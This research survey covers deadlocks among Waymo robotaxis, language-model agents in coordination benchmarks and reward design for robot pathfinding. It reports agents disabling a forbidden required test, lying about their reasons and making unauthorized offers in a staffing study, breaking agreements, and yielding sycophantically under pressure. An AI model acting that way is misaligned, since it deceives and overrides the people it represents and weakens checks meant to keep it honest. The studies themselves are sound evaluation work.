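The third jam followed the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. The bridge was closed, and heavy traffic built up as crowds tried to leave. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that these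 cars' batteries ran down while they idled in the jam, and that the dead cars then blocked traffic for hours.

Waymo's cars did not cause all of this congestion. In a letter about that night, Uber blamed Waymo for several obstructions, but the two companies compete for passengers. Barmann (2026) notes in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that the sheer number of cars was also a cause. Many people in the area also lost phone service. That may have cut some cars off from remote help, but Waymo's statement mentioned only "extreme traffic congestion".

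These jams had different causes, so they needed different remedies:

| Date | Why Waymo cars stayed put | Mutual waiting? | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2025 | Two had touched, and a third could not pass | No sign of it | A quick check of the two cars, by camera or in person |
| 20 December 2025 | They were waiting for remote confirmation | Possibly, where cars blocked one another | Fewer requests, and answers in the right order |
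| 4 July 2026 | They were stuck in traffic, and some then ran out of power | Perhaps in the general gridlock, but not once a battery was flat | Leaving the area early, with enough charge to park |

### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the December outage, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised better emergency planning and further training for first responders, having already trained more than 25,000.

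Critics thought Waymo should have prepared for a power outage much earlier. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called it a preview of what would happen in an earthquake and suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials.

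Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested three possible reasons why the cars had stayed still for so long. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected every suggestion the remote workers made, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation of a backlog best fits the third reason, but does not rule out the others for individual cars.

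The July jam suggests that better handling of dark signals solved only part of the problem. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo had only a few dozen remote workers, so they could not free 100 stuck cars at once. Cars programmed to deal with power cuts also need a way to deal with crowds, closed roads and weak phone signals.

### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a statement from the state's motor vehicle department, describes two that apply directly to blocked streets:

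- **Thirty-second response.** Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the car is doing and where it is. The California State Assembly's paper gives a start date of 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks jam.
- **Two-minute directive.** Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

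The 30-second rule would have prevented the 53-minute wait on the phone, but it doesn't set a time by which the car must move. The two-minute limit doesn't either, because it applies to the company's instruction. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, officials changed the wording to match state law, which requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet". On a street as crowded as those around the Presidio, a car could receive that instruction on time and still be unable to leave.

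Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must state how long the car stood there, what the company tried, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars were stuck at once.

This definition leaves out a car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on by itself. Many of the 1,593 long stops in December may have been like this, although the published figures don't show whether they were. A better rule would also count any stop in a traffic lane that lasted longer than, say, two minutes without an ordinary reason such as a red light or a queue ahead. Regulators could then see delays building up before cars needed towing.

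The department can now limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, where previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. This makes enforcement more likely, because a regulator may hesitate to close a whole taxi service over a few blocked junctions. Police can also issue notices when driverless cars break traffic rules, but the notices carry no specified penalty.

### Designing a stop that frees others

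The best time to choose a stopping place is before the car enters space that others need. Suppose a taxi travelling at 25 miles per hour detects a dark traffic signal 200 metres ahead. If it asks for advice at once, a remote worker has about 18 seconds to answer before it reaches the junction. If no answer comes, the taxi can pull over before the junction and let traffic pass while it waits. If it asks only after entering the junction, it blocks traffic until the answer arrives.

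A parking space won't always be free, so designers should rank the alternatives. An empty driveway or a bus stop may be acceptable for a minute but not for an hour, and the car should keep clear of junctions, tram tracks and fire station exits if it can. Smith proposed such a ranking for minimal risk conditions, from stopping on the spot to reaching a parking lot.

Stops also need a time limit because the harm they do grows faster than their length. Suppose *q* cars a minute arrive behind a stopped taxi and cannot get round it. If the taxi stays for *T* minutes, the cars lose a total of *qT*²/2 minutes, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. With ten cars a minute, a two-minute stop wastes 20 minutes of other people's time, and a ten-minute stop, which is only five times as long, wastes 500.

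When the limit runs out, the car should try something else, but not drive forward just because time has passed. After 30 seconds, it might look for a safe place to pull over. After two minutes, it might ask the company to send somebody, even if it is still waiting for remote advice. An electric car also has to act while it has enough charge left to move. A car that has 8 kilowatt-hours left and needs 2 to reach a safe parking place can use 6 while it waits. If it uses 3 kilowatts while standing, it can wait for at most two hours.

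Companies also need to decide which car to help first. Suppose three taxis are stopped in a line, the back one asked for help first and the front one last, and the only available worker needs two minutes for each car. If the worker answers requests in the order they arrived, all three taxis are stuck until the front one gets its answer after six minutes. If the worker starts at the front, they leave after two, four and six minutes, so their total wait falls from 18 minutes to 12. Each car can also act on its advice right away, so the advice is less likely to be out of date.

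For cars in different streets, the worker could start with the one that blocks the most traffic per minute of work needed to free it. A taxi holding up twelve cars should then come before one holding up two, if both take equally long to free. A car blocking an ambulance should come before both. To set this order, the company needs a map of which car is blocking which, including vehicles it doesn't own.

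Remote help also has to keep up when many cars need it at once. Suppose a company's workers can answer 40 requests a minute, which is enough on an ordinary day, but a power cut raises demand to 50. The queue then grows by 10 requests a minute for as long as the power is out. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach the front.

The company could hire more workers, but reducing the number of requests may help more. If one worker can confirm that the signals are out across a whole district, the cars there don't each need to send a request. Waymo's power-cut updates could reduce requests in a similar way. But one wrong answer could then affect hundreds of cars, so each car must still check for cross traffic and pedestrians before it moves.

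Remote workers can't help a car that has lost its connection, so it needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as driving slowly to the nearest legal parking place while its sensors still work. If it can't do that, someone on the street has to be able to move it. A California law passed in 2024 allows emergency officials to do so. This may clear the street sooner than waiting for a tow truck, but it takes those officials away from the emergency they came for.

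## How language-model agents behave when stuck

An agent built on a language model rarely has a specific rule for what to do when it is stuck, unlike a driverless taxi that its makers programmed to stop and ask for advice. The agent relies on general training and a few paragraphs of instructions, so researchers have to put it in a deadlock to find out what it does. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some agents blocked one another even when the way was clear, while others gave up a better deal as soon as a teammate threatened to leave.

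### Language models at the philosophers' table

In *DPBench*, five copies of one language model play the dining philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can pick up the left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats and then puts them down automatically. If two reach for the same fork, the software gives it to the philosopher with the lower number. A game lasts up to 30 steps. The instructions explain what a deadlock is and tell the philosophers to avoid it, but don't explain how.

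The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The table shows how often their games ended in deadlock.

| Player | Games of each kind | All acting at once | 95% confidence interval | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% | 0% |
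| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 5–30% | 0% |

With so few games, GPT-5.2's result is hard to tell apart from random play. The other four models did clearly worse than random when everybody acted at once, because five copies of one model tend to all reach for the same side, which random players rarely do. But random play wastes moves. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok completed about 50% more meals per step than the random players, even though they deadlocked more often.

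The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as all five forks are taken and nobody has two. A philosopher could still put a fork down at the next step, so the figures measure how often agents reach this state, not whether one of them would back out of it. The benchmark also counts a game as a deadlock if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough.

### What freed the philosophers

The researchers then tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most, and changed one condition at a time. Every row except the last describes five philosophers acting at once.

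| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Instructions that leave out the goal | 100% | 0 |
| A record of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
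| An odd-even rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails because the philosophers all announce their plans at the same time and then have to act. They may learn that they are about to clash, but they can't agree on who will change course before acting. Three rounds let them adjust, but require four to five times as many calls to the model. Gemini's actions matched its stated plans about 76% of the time, so its messages were informative but not fully reliable.

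Under the odd-even rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. This prevents a ring of waiting philosophers, as Havender's fixed order does. Gemini followed the rule so exactly that all 20 games produced the same number of meals. The philosophers also shared the meals less evenly than in any other condition in the study. The rule sends some neighbours to the same fork first, and the software always favours the lower-numbered philosopher, so the other probably went hungry for long stretches.

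The effect of advising philosophers to predict their neighbours' actions is harder to interpret because the advice also included a hint to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. The improvement may have come from that hint rather than from better predictions.

Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% with ten philosophers. *DPBench* attributes the drop to the larger number of possible arrangements, only one of which is a deadlock, but that can't fully explain it. If each philosopher independently did the same as the rest 98% of the time, all five would match in 90% of games and all ten in 82%. Gemini may play differently when its instructions mention ten philosophers.

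These results are good evidence that a clear rule or a real discussion can prevent deadlocks in a model that otherwise falls into them. They are weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that the conditions, rather than the model's capability, decide the outcome. The researchers tried most of the changes on one model, with 20 games per change, and the five models had behaved very differently under identical conditions.

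### Waiting while a fork is free

Taking turns, which lets each philosopher see what the previous one did, solved the problem for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 12 of 20 games. In those games it spent about 36% of its moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini in successful games. Many of its other moves were attempts to pick up a fork it couldn't get. No philosopher put a fork down or ever held two before time ran out. Grok 4.1 had a milder version of the same trouble.

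In these games at least one fork was free and some philosopher could have gone on to eat, so they were not strictly deadlocks. The agents gave way when nobody needed them to, which left the table just as stuck as if they had refused to give way.

*DPBench* suggests that Claude strongly tends to wait when unsure and that instructions discouraging this would probably help, but the researchers tested neither idea. The time limit may also have mattered. The paper is inconsistent about whether all five philosophers act in order within a step or only one does. If only one did, each had six turns in the whole game, and a few needless waits would have been enough to fail.

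### Giving in to a pushy teammate

Newer models have the opposite fault when pressured. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on eight kinds of teamwork, including handling conflict. In the conflict tasks, a model and a teammate divide some supplies, and the model is instructed to maximize their combined score. The teammate follows a script in which it insists on its own split, tries to make the model feel guilty and threatens to walk away.

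The researchers looked most closely at five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Working alone with all the facts, these models found the best split every time. With an ordinary teammate, they found it in 84% of runs and accepted a weaker offer in 6%. With the pushy teammate, they accepted the weaker offer in 81% of runs and fully passed only 14%. They asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs, so a failure to listen does not explain these results.

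In one task, two groups going on a camping trip had to share three packages each of food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 led one group, and the leader of the other demanded most of the supplies for a sick grandfather. Claude asked what each side valued, worked out the best split and proposed it. When the other leader threatened to leave, Claude agreed to that leader's version of the split.

| Outcome | Claude's group | Other group | Total |
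|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's proposal | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| The other leader's proposal | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The concession left both groups worse off, including the one that had demanded it. If Claude had repeated its proposal, the script would have accepted it.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, a weaker model, did better on a similar task by being stubborn. It miscalculated the value of both splits but kept proposing its own split, and the teammate gave in. GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated that the best split was worth 42 points but accepted 40 when the teammate threatened to leave.

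More reasoning made agents more likely to give in to the pushy teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 90% of runs at its default setting and in 96% when it could reason for longer. In one camping task, Gemini 4 Argon passed all three runs at its default setting and failed all three at a higher reasoning setting. At the default setting, it asked about the other group's needs before proposing anything. In the high-effort run that Wu and colleagues describe, it guessed those needs, got a flat refusal, apologised for overcomplicating things and accepted the teammate's first demand.

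### Was giving in a mistake?

The benchmark gives an agent a score of 1 if it meets every requirement, including getting the best deal, 0.5 if it holds firm without meeting them all, and 0 if it gives in. An agent that refuses to budge and gets no deal can therefore score higher than one that settles for a deal worth 37 out of 39 points.

This is hard to defend as a measure of what the team gains. Wu and colleagues report that models reached an agreement in 97% of the runs where they conceded, and those agreements achieved 93% of the best possible joint value. When models held firm but fell short of a full pass, their agreements achieved 92%, but they reached one in only 61% of runs. If no deal counts as zero, conceding yielded an average of about 90% of the best possible value, and this kind of firmness about 56%.

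That comparison leaves out the runs in which holding firm worked. The leading models held firm and passed in 14% of runs, and held firm without passing in about 5%. If the runs that didn't pass scored 56%, the average for all models, then holding firm averaged about 88% overall, roughly the same as conceding. This estimate is rough, because models may have held firm in the easier tasks.

Which models look good on conflict depends on the measure. Nemotron 3 Ultra has the highest conflict score of the models compared, 53 out of 100, but its teams earned the lowest share of the available points, 67%. GPT-6.1 Sol scores only 19, yet its teams earned the highest share, 95%. Wu and colleagues publish both measures. Switching between them hardly changes the overall ranking, because conflict is only one of the eight skills.

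Whether an agent should hold firm depends on how likely the other side is to carry out its threat. In the camping example, giving in loses 2 points and a walkout loses 29, so holding firm is better on average only if the chance of a walkout is below 2 in 29, or about 7%. A sensible opponent would not walk out here, because it would end up with 5 points instead of 24 by insisting on a deal worth 23. Claude had both sides' values and could have worked this out.

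People don't always act so sensibly, however. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) analysed 248 role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller who had insulted each other in online reviews. Someone walked away in 13% of them. If the other camper were that likely to leave, Claude would have been right to settle. But an angry dispute differs from planning a trip, so the figure shows only that a 7% risk is not far-fetched.

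Kwon and colleagues also ran 250 simulated disputes for each of four language models, with the same model on both sides and a personality assigned to each agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never walked away, while GPT-4.1 walked away in 22% of disputes and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%. These models are now old, but the spread is a reason not to assume that all language models negotiate alike.

A single negotiation also can't show the effects of habitual yielding. A teammate who learns that threats always work may demand more next time, just as pedestrians might take advantage of a car that always stops. The scripted teammate learns nothing between runs, so the 93% may overstate what a model would keep in repeated negotiations.

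### Two agents that both refuse

Agents don't always give way under pressure. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divide up work for their employees. Two projects each need a data scientist. One will work on search with an engineer called Bob, and the other will review the company's testing platform with a product manager called Dan. The two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told friends in private messages that they won't work with Bob again because he has repeatedly harassed them.

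Their agents can read those messages. The agents have instructions to handle the staffing without waiting for approval and not to reveal anything the employee has shared privately. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking anyone who refuses a project what the real obstacle is. The staffing board locks after half an hour. The manager's agent has instructions not to make the decision for them.

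The researchers ran this ten times with each of seven open-weight models. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both projects staffed. In five of those 16, one agent put its employee's skills first and chose the search project from the start. In the other 65 of the 70 runs, both agents wanted the review, and one gave way in 11. Two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, left the search project unstaffed in all 20 of their runs.

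Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, such as claiming that Alice was well prepared for a review she had privately said she would fail to deliver. Some agents offered favours that their employees had not authorized in return for the better project. These offers helped change the outcome in only one run.

Some agents, most often Dan's, proposed settling the matter with a coin toss. In a version with stricter secrecy instructions, an agent mentioned tossing a coin or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents actually did so in only two. The loser in one run kept its claim to the review, while the loser in the other, which had promised beforehand to accept the result, moved to the search project. In another run, Carol's agent refused on procedural grounds, but its real objection, stated in its private reasoning, was the 50% chance of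 being paired with Bob.

The coin toss helped little because each agent, unlike the robots in the game of chicken, considered giving way worse than a stalemate, so the loser had no reason to obey the result. The toss could work only if the agents bound themselves to the result beforehand or someone enforced it.

Taraz and colleagues also changed Alice's reason for avoiding Bob while leaving Carol's the same. They ran each version eight times, using two models, with a chair who did not press for reasons.

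| Alice's reason | Did she threaten to quit? | Runs in which she ended up on Bob's project |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| His laugh, his humming and other mannerisms | No | 6 of 8 |
| His accent | No | 6 of 8 |
| His accent, with much stronger feelings | Yes | 6 of 8 |

Alice's agent held out when it thought her reason was serious and usually gave way when it didn't. In the last version, the agent recognised the objection as prejudice in all eight runs. But the comparison is flawed because Alice's friends supported her about the harassment and criticised her about the accent, and the agent may have followed their lead. The researchers also included no strong reason to yield on Carol's side, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would weigh two unequal claims.

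An agent that refuses to place its employee beside a harasser is arguably doing its job, and the researchers had deliberately closed off the sensible ways out, so it would be unfair to call the unresolved runs stubbornness. The researchers searched 88 runs for cooperation and found four in which the two agents stopped competing and left the matter to the manager. In two of those, each agent first told the other that it had a private objection, without revealing it. That is a good way to handle a concession that neither agent has the authority to make, but it only works if the manager is willing to decide.

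### Agreements that fall apart

Even agents that reach an agreement may not keep it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought materials from a shared supply over four rounds. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixtures of materials, such as wood and stone. Each could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeded the supply, neither earned a point.

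In 720 games, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash ordered too much in 16% of rounds, even after talking first. This is the same failure as two robots entering a corridor together. The rate was 25% when the agents' interests conflicted most and 7% when both could have everything they wanted.

In 42% of the failed rounds, an agent had abandoned something it had agreed to. For example, an agent might propose taking six units of stone, get the other agent's acceptance, then notice a more valuable project and order eight. Sometimes the agent that had suggested a split worked out a new one without referring to the old one. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed only moderately with human readers, so the 42% is approximate.

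The agents did learn from outright failure. After ordering too much, they repeated the same orders less than 1% of the time. They learned less from mediocre results, repeating the same orders in 29% of cases when a round had gone through but could have gone better. They also rarely took turns. When alternating which agent did better would have been a fair solution, the advantage switched between consecutive rounds only 16% of the time, and it alternated through all four rounds in about 2% of games.

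### Agents that share a codebase

Software teams now run several coding agents on one project, where two agents may need to change the same file. There is less direct evidence about how agents behave when their work conflicts. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Khatua and others in which pairs of coding agents performed 30% worse than agents working alone. The pairs sent vague messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners would do. None of these faults is itself a deadlock, so the study shows that coding agents have difficulty sharing work but doesn't show how often they block one another.

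Coding agents can also give way when they shouldn't. In one of Wu and colleagues' software tasks, a teammate asks the model to approve switching off a required test, which its instructions forbid. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request. Approvals fell to 8% when fifteen neutral teammates replaced the supporters, so the size of the group did not cause the increase. Claude Fable 5.1 approved in none of the runs with one teammate and in 11% with sixteen, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

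A team of agents can settle a disagreement by agreeing on the wrong action. If fifteen copies of one model all want to skip a failing test, the sixteenth gets no new evidence from their agreement, because they probably share the same reasoning and mistake. An agent that checks other agents' work should treat a forbidden act as forbidden, however many of them ask for it.

### Why models block in one setting and fold in another

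How a model behaves when stuck seems to depend heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 ran out of time in 60% of its turn-by-turn games at the philosophers' table, Opus 5 left every staffing run unresolved, and Opus 5.5 gave in to the pushy teammate nine times out of ten. Differences between the versions may explain some of this, but some models took part in two of the studies. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, reached an agreement with the pushy teammate in 96% of runs and fully passed only 5%. It was also one of the seven models in the staffing study, where more than three-quarters of runs across all models ended in a stalemate.

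In the bargaining studies, agents failed at problems they could solve alone when another agent was involved, so lack of individual ability does not explain the failures. Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Yao and colleagues used only problems that all three of their models had solved alone with full information.

Pairs of agents with strongly conflicting interests earned 63% of the best possible total when they could talk, but only 18% when Yao and colleagues took away the messages. To test whether hidden information explained the remaining shortfall, the researchers showed one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, each other's projects from the start. Clashes fell from 12% of rounds to 8%, but the pair found the best solution no more often than before and broke agreements almost as often. They also became much more likely to stick with a poor first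 plan. Evidently, agents can know what the other side wants and still fail to settle on a plan and carry it out.

Similarity between the agents probably contributes to blocking. In the games with the most conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 11% of rounds when they played each other. Two copies of Sonnet did so in 30%, and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 23%. This fits the theory that identical agents need some form of symmetry breaking. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the models also differ in how readily they defer. Sonnet accepted 44% of the explicit proposals it received, and GPT-5 mini only 21%.

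Making agents different from each other is not enough to solve the problem, as agents also coordinate badly with partners they have never met. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* attributes this partly to the agents' poor grasp of what makes coordination difficult. The agents also made little use of the meanings of words, which could have helped them. For example, two strangers could both choose a room labelled "Meeting point" over one labelled "Store 4" without exchanging a message.

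Pressure is the factor most clearly shown to make agents give in, because Wu and colleagues changed the teammate's behaviour and kept the task the same. Under pressure, the leading models' rate of accepting a weaker offer rose from 6% to 81%. More capable models gave in less than others to an ordinary teammate, so they do not yield easily in general. The staffing study suggests that pressure has limits, since agents resisted a persistent chair when yielding would have harmed the person they represented.

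These results suggest that whether an agent concedes depends on what conceding requires it to do. In the camping tasks, the teammate has made an offer, and the model can end an unpleasant argument by accepting it and losing a point or two. In the staffing task, accepting would betray the agent's principal. At a silent philosophers' table, nobody makes an offer or asks for anything, so a philosopher has to decide unprompted to hold back, and every copy has the same reason to leave that to another. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody has tested it by putting one model in all three situations and changing one feature at a time.

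Training may be a deeper cause. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable to users, which could make them quick to accept a teammate's demand. Yao and colleagues note that deferring to a first proposal resembles sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Wu and colleagues found that models with better teamwork skills in other areas asked more about a teammate's needs and also gave in more often, but this is only a correlation among 18 models. Showing that training makes agents give in would require comparing the same model before and after a change in its training, and none of these studies did that.

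## Training an agent to concede

Researchers who build robot navigation software have directly compared agents trained in different ways. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adopts the behaviour that earns the highest total. What the agent learns about giving way depends on what it is rewarded for and which partners it practises with.

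### Why a selfish reward teaches blocking

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated robots, eight at a time, to cross a grid to their goals. A robot lost 0.3 points for each move, 0.5 for each step it stood still away from its goal, and 2 for a collision. It lost nothing while it stood on its goal and earned 20 points when all the robots were on their goals at once.

Suppose robot A has reached its goal in a narrow passage, and robot B needs to get past. To let B through, A has to move aside, wait one step and come back, which loses it 1.1 points. Staying put loses A nothing, and B's delay lowers only B's reward. Robots trained without any correction for this learned to drive to their goals as fast as possible and never leave them.

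Robots that blocked others lowered their own scores too, because making way would have ended the run sooner and earned every robot more. They probably didn't learn this from the bonus for finishing because it came late and depended on seven other robots, so it was only weakly linked to a single step aside. Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried sharing rewards among nearby robots, but noticed no change in behaviour.

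### Charging a robot for being in the way

Their solution was a blocking penalty. While A stands on its goal, the training software runs a test for each other robot:

1. It finds the shortest path from B's position to B's goal, with A in place.
2. It removes A from the map and finds B's shortest path again.
3. If the second path is more than 10 steps shorter, or exists only without A, A is blocking B and loses 2 points.

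A now loses more by staying put for one step than by stepping aside and coming back. The robots also learned to predict whether they were blocking anyone, which helped them connect the penalty with its cause.

The penalty was one of three measures. The robots also imitated a central planner in half of the training runs, and the software favoured small, crowded grids where they often met. Training went worse when the researchers removed any one of the three. With all three, teams of up to 1,024 robots nearly always succeeded on a large empty grid. On a small grid dense with obstacles, teams of more than eight struggled, while the central planner could handle 64 robots.

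Later methods changed the size of the penalty. *ALPHA* (2023) multiplies it by the number of robots blocked, so a robot that blocks five others is penalized five times as much as a robot that blocks one.

Blocking penalties miss some obstructions. *PRIMAL* penalizes a robot for blocking only when it is on its goal, so two robots face to face in mid-corridor incur no extra penalty. A robot that forces a detour of nine steps isn't penalized either. A sign of this weakness would be robots that leave their goals readily but still jam in corridors.

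Other parts of the reward can work against conceding. In *PRIMAL*, a robot that waits ten steps for another to pass loses 5 points, while one that drives around for ten steps loses only 3. The difference encourages robots to explore, but it also discourages them from waiting. *ALPHA* penalizes waiting and moving equally.

*ALPHA* also dropped the reward for arriving at a goal, because a large one might encourage bad decisions. Suppose a robot earns 5 points each time it arrives and loses 0.6 by stepping off its goal and back. It can repeat this forever, gaining 4.4 points each time. A designer who counts only how often robots make way could mistake this for courtesy. A sign of the problem is that retreats increase while completed deliveries do not. Giving the reward only once per delivery removes the incentive.

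### Learning who should go first

A penalty signals to a robot that it is in the way, but doesn't determine which of two robots should move when both try to enter the same cell. PIBT settles this with priorities that grow over time. *SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) instead had robots estimate the priorities from experience.

Each robot learns to predict the total reward it can still expect, called its value. When A and B are about to collide, the software estimates how the whole team's value would change if A went first and B chose another move, and then the reverse. Each robot gets a score:

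score = change in team value + *μ* × (its distance to its goal ÷ the combined distance of both)

The software then draws the winner at random. A's chance of going first is e^(A's score) divided by the sum of e^(A's score) and e^(B's score). The paper's printed equation subtracts the new team value from the old one, which would favour the worse move, but its explanation implies the reverse, so this report subtracts the old value from the new one.

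Suppose the team's value would rise by 1 if A went first and by 0.5 if B did. Without the distance term, A would go first 62% of the time. But A is 2 cells from its goal and B is 8 cells from its own, so A's share of the total distance is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. If *μ* is 1, adding these shares brings the scores to 1.2 and 1.3, and B goes first 52% of the time. The term favors the robot with farther to go because a robot that reaches its goal first may park in the other's path.

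On a 40-by-40 grid with 128 robots and obstacles in 30% of the cells, *SCRIMP* brought every robot to its goal in 58% of runs. A central planner with a five-minute limit did so in 20%, and two other learned methods never did. The messages that *SCRIMP*'s robots exchange and a reward for exploring also contributed to these gains. In a separate test of the tie-breaking, Wang and colleagues found that letting one robot go first worked much better than stopping both, and that learned priorities worked better than random ones.

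The calculation needs value estimates from every robot involved, and another company's robot would not supply any. A fleet could therefore do well among its own robots and still have no way to break a deadlock with an outside robot.

### Rewards that weigh other parties' outcomes

Another approach is to put other parties' gains and losses directly into the reward. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. They express it as an angle, *θ*, which engineers use to set an agent's reward:

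reward = cos(*θ*) × own payoff + sin(*θ*) × others' payoff

When *θ* is 0°, the agent counts only its own payoff; at 45° it counts its own and other people's equally, and at 90° it counts only other people's. Suppose backing off would lower the agent's payoff by 8 and raise the others' payoff by 20. The agent concedes if −8 cos(*θ*) + 20 sin(*θ*) is greater than zero, which is true when tan(*θ*) is greater than 8/20, or *θ* is above about 22°.

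| Angle | Reward for backing off | Does it concede? |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −8.0 | No |
| 10° | −4.4 | No |
| 22° | 0.1 | Just |
| 45° | 8.5 | Yes |
| 90° | 20.0 | Yes |

The agent concedes when tan(*θ*) exceeds its own loss divided by the others' gain. At 45° it makes exactly the concessions that help others more than they hurt it. Above 45° it becomes wasteful. At 60°, for example, it would give up 34 so that others gain 20.

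Designers also have to decide whether "others' payoff" is a total or an average. If four robots share the gain of 20, their average gain is 5, and an agent that uses the average concedes only if its angle is above 58°. If a designer switched from totals to averages without changing the angle, a robot that used to give way could stop doing so.

In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024), each robot chooses its own angle, between 0° and 45°, as conditions change. It applies this angle to one partner, the robot whose best route conflicts most with its own. All the robots run the same software, but they can choose different angles, which breaks the symmetry between them. If two are about to collide, only the one with the higher angle receives the collision penalty, so it has more reason to yield.

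The researchers started with a modified *PRIMAL* and added one component at a time. The table shows the average number of times that robots in a team of eight blocked others.

| Version | Random map | Rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified *PRIMAL* | 6.9 | 3.1 | 27.2 |
| With a stronger network | 2.8 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| With social orientation added | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| With the tie-breaking rule added | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

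The third row also includes the choice of partner and messages about each robot's angle, so the improvement is not due to the new reward alone. But blocking fell by at least four-fifths on every map, which is strong evidence that the combination works. Angles assigned at random did significantly worse than chosen ones, and when the software changed them at every step, training never stabilized. Giving the robots different angles is therefore not enough, because the right robot has to yield. The method still failed to resolve some jams in rooms and mazes.

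A robot that chooses its own angle may also make its losses look smaller. If it loses 2 points and its partner loses none, its reward is −2 at 0° but only −1.4 at 45°, so caring more about its partner improves its reward although neither robot is better off. He and colleagues give a proof that raising the angle can never raise the reward, but this case contradicts it. They also define a separate reward for the choice of angle, based on both robots' results, which should limit the problem. A designer could detect the problem by checking whether robots with high angles make way.

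### Social orientation on the road

Engineers have used the angle both to predict human drivers and to train self-driving cars. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* estimates drivers' angles from how they merge onto a highway or turn left across traffic, which reduced errors in predicting their movements by 25%. Better predictions help a car judge who will let it in, but they don't show that the car itself yields well.

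*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests yielding more directly. In its simulation, a human-driven car has to merge into a stream that includes automated cars. When the automated cars' rewards gave no weight to the human driver, most merges failed, even if the automated cars cooperated with one another. When the rewards included the human driver, an automated car gave up some of its own progress to guide the traffic and open a gap. No car in the simulator could stop on the ramp or the highway, so every failed merge ended in a crash. Real drivers can brake, so failed merges on real roads would more often cause delays.

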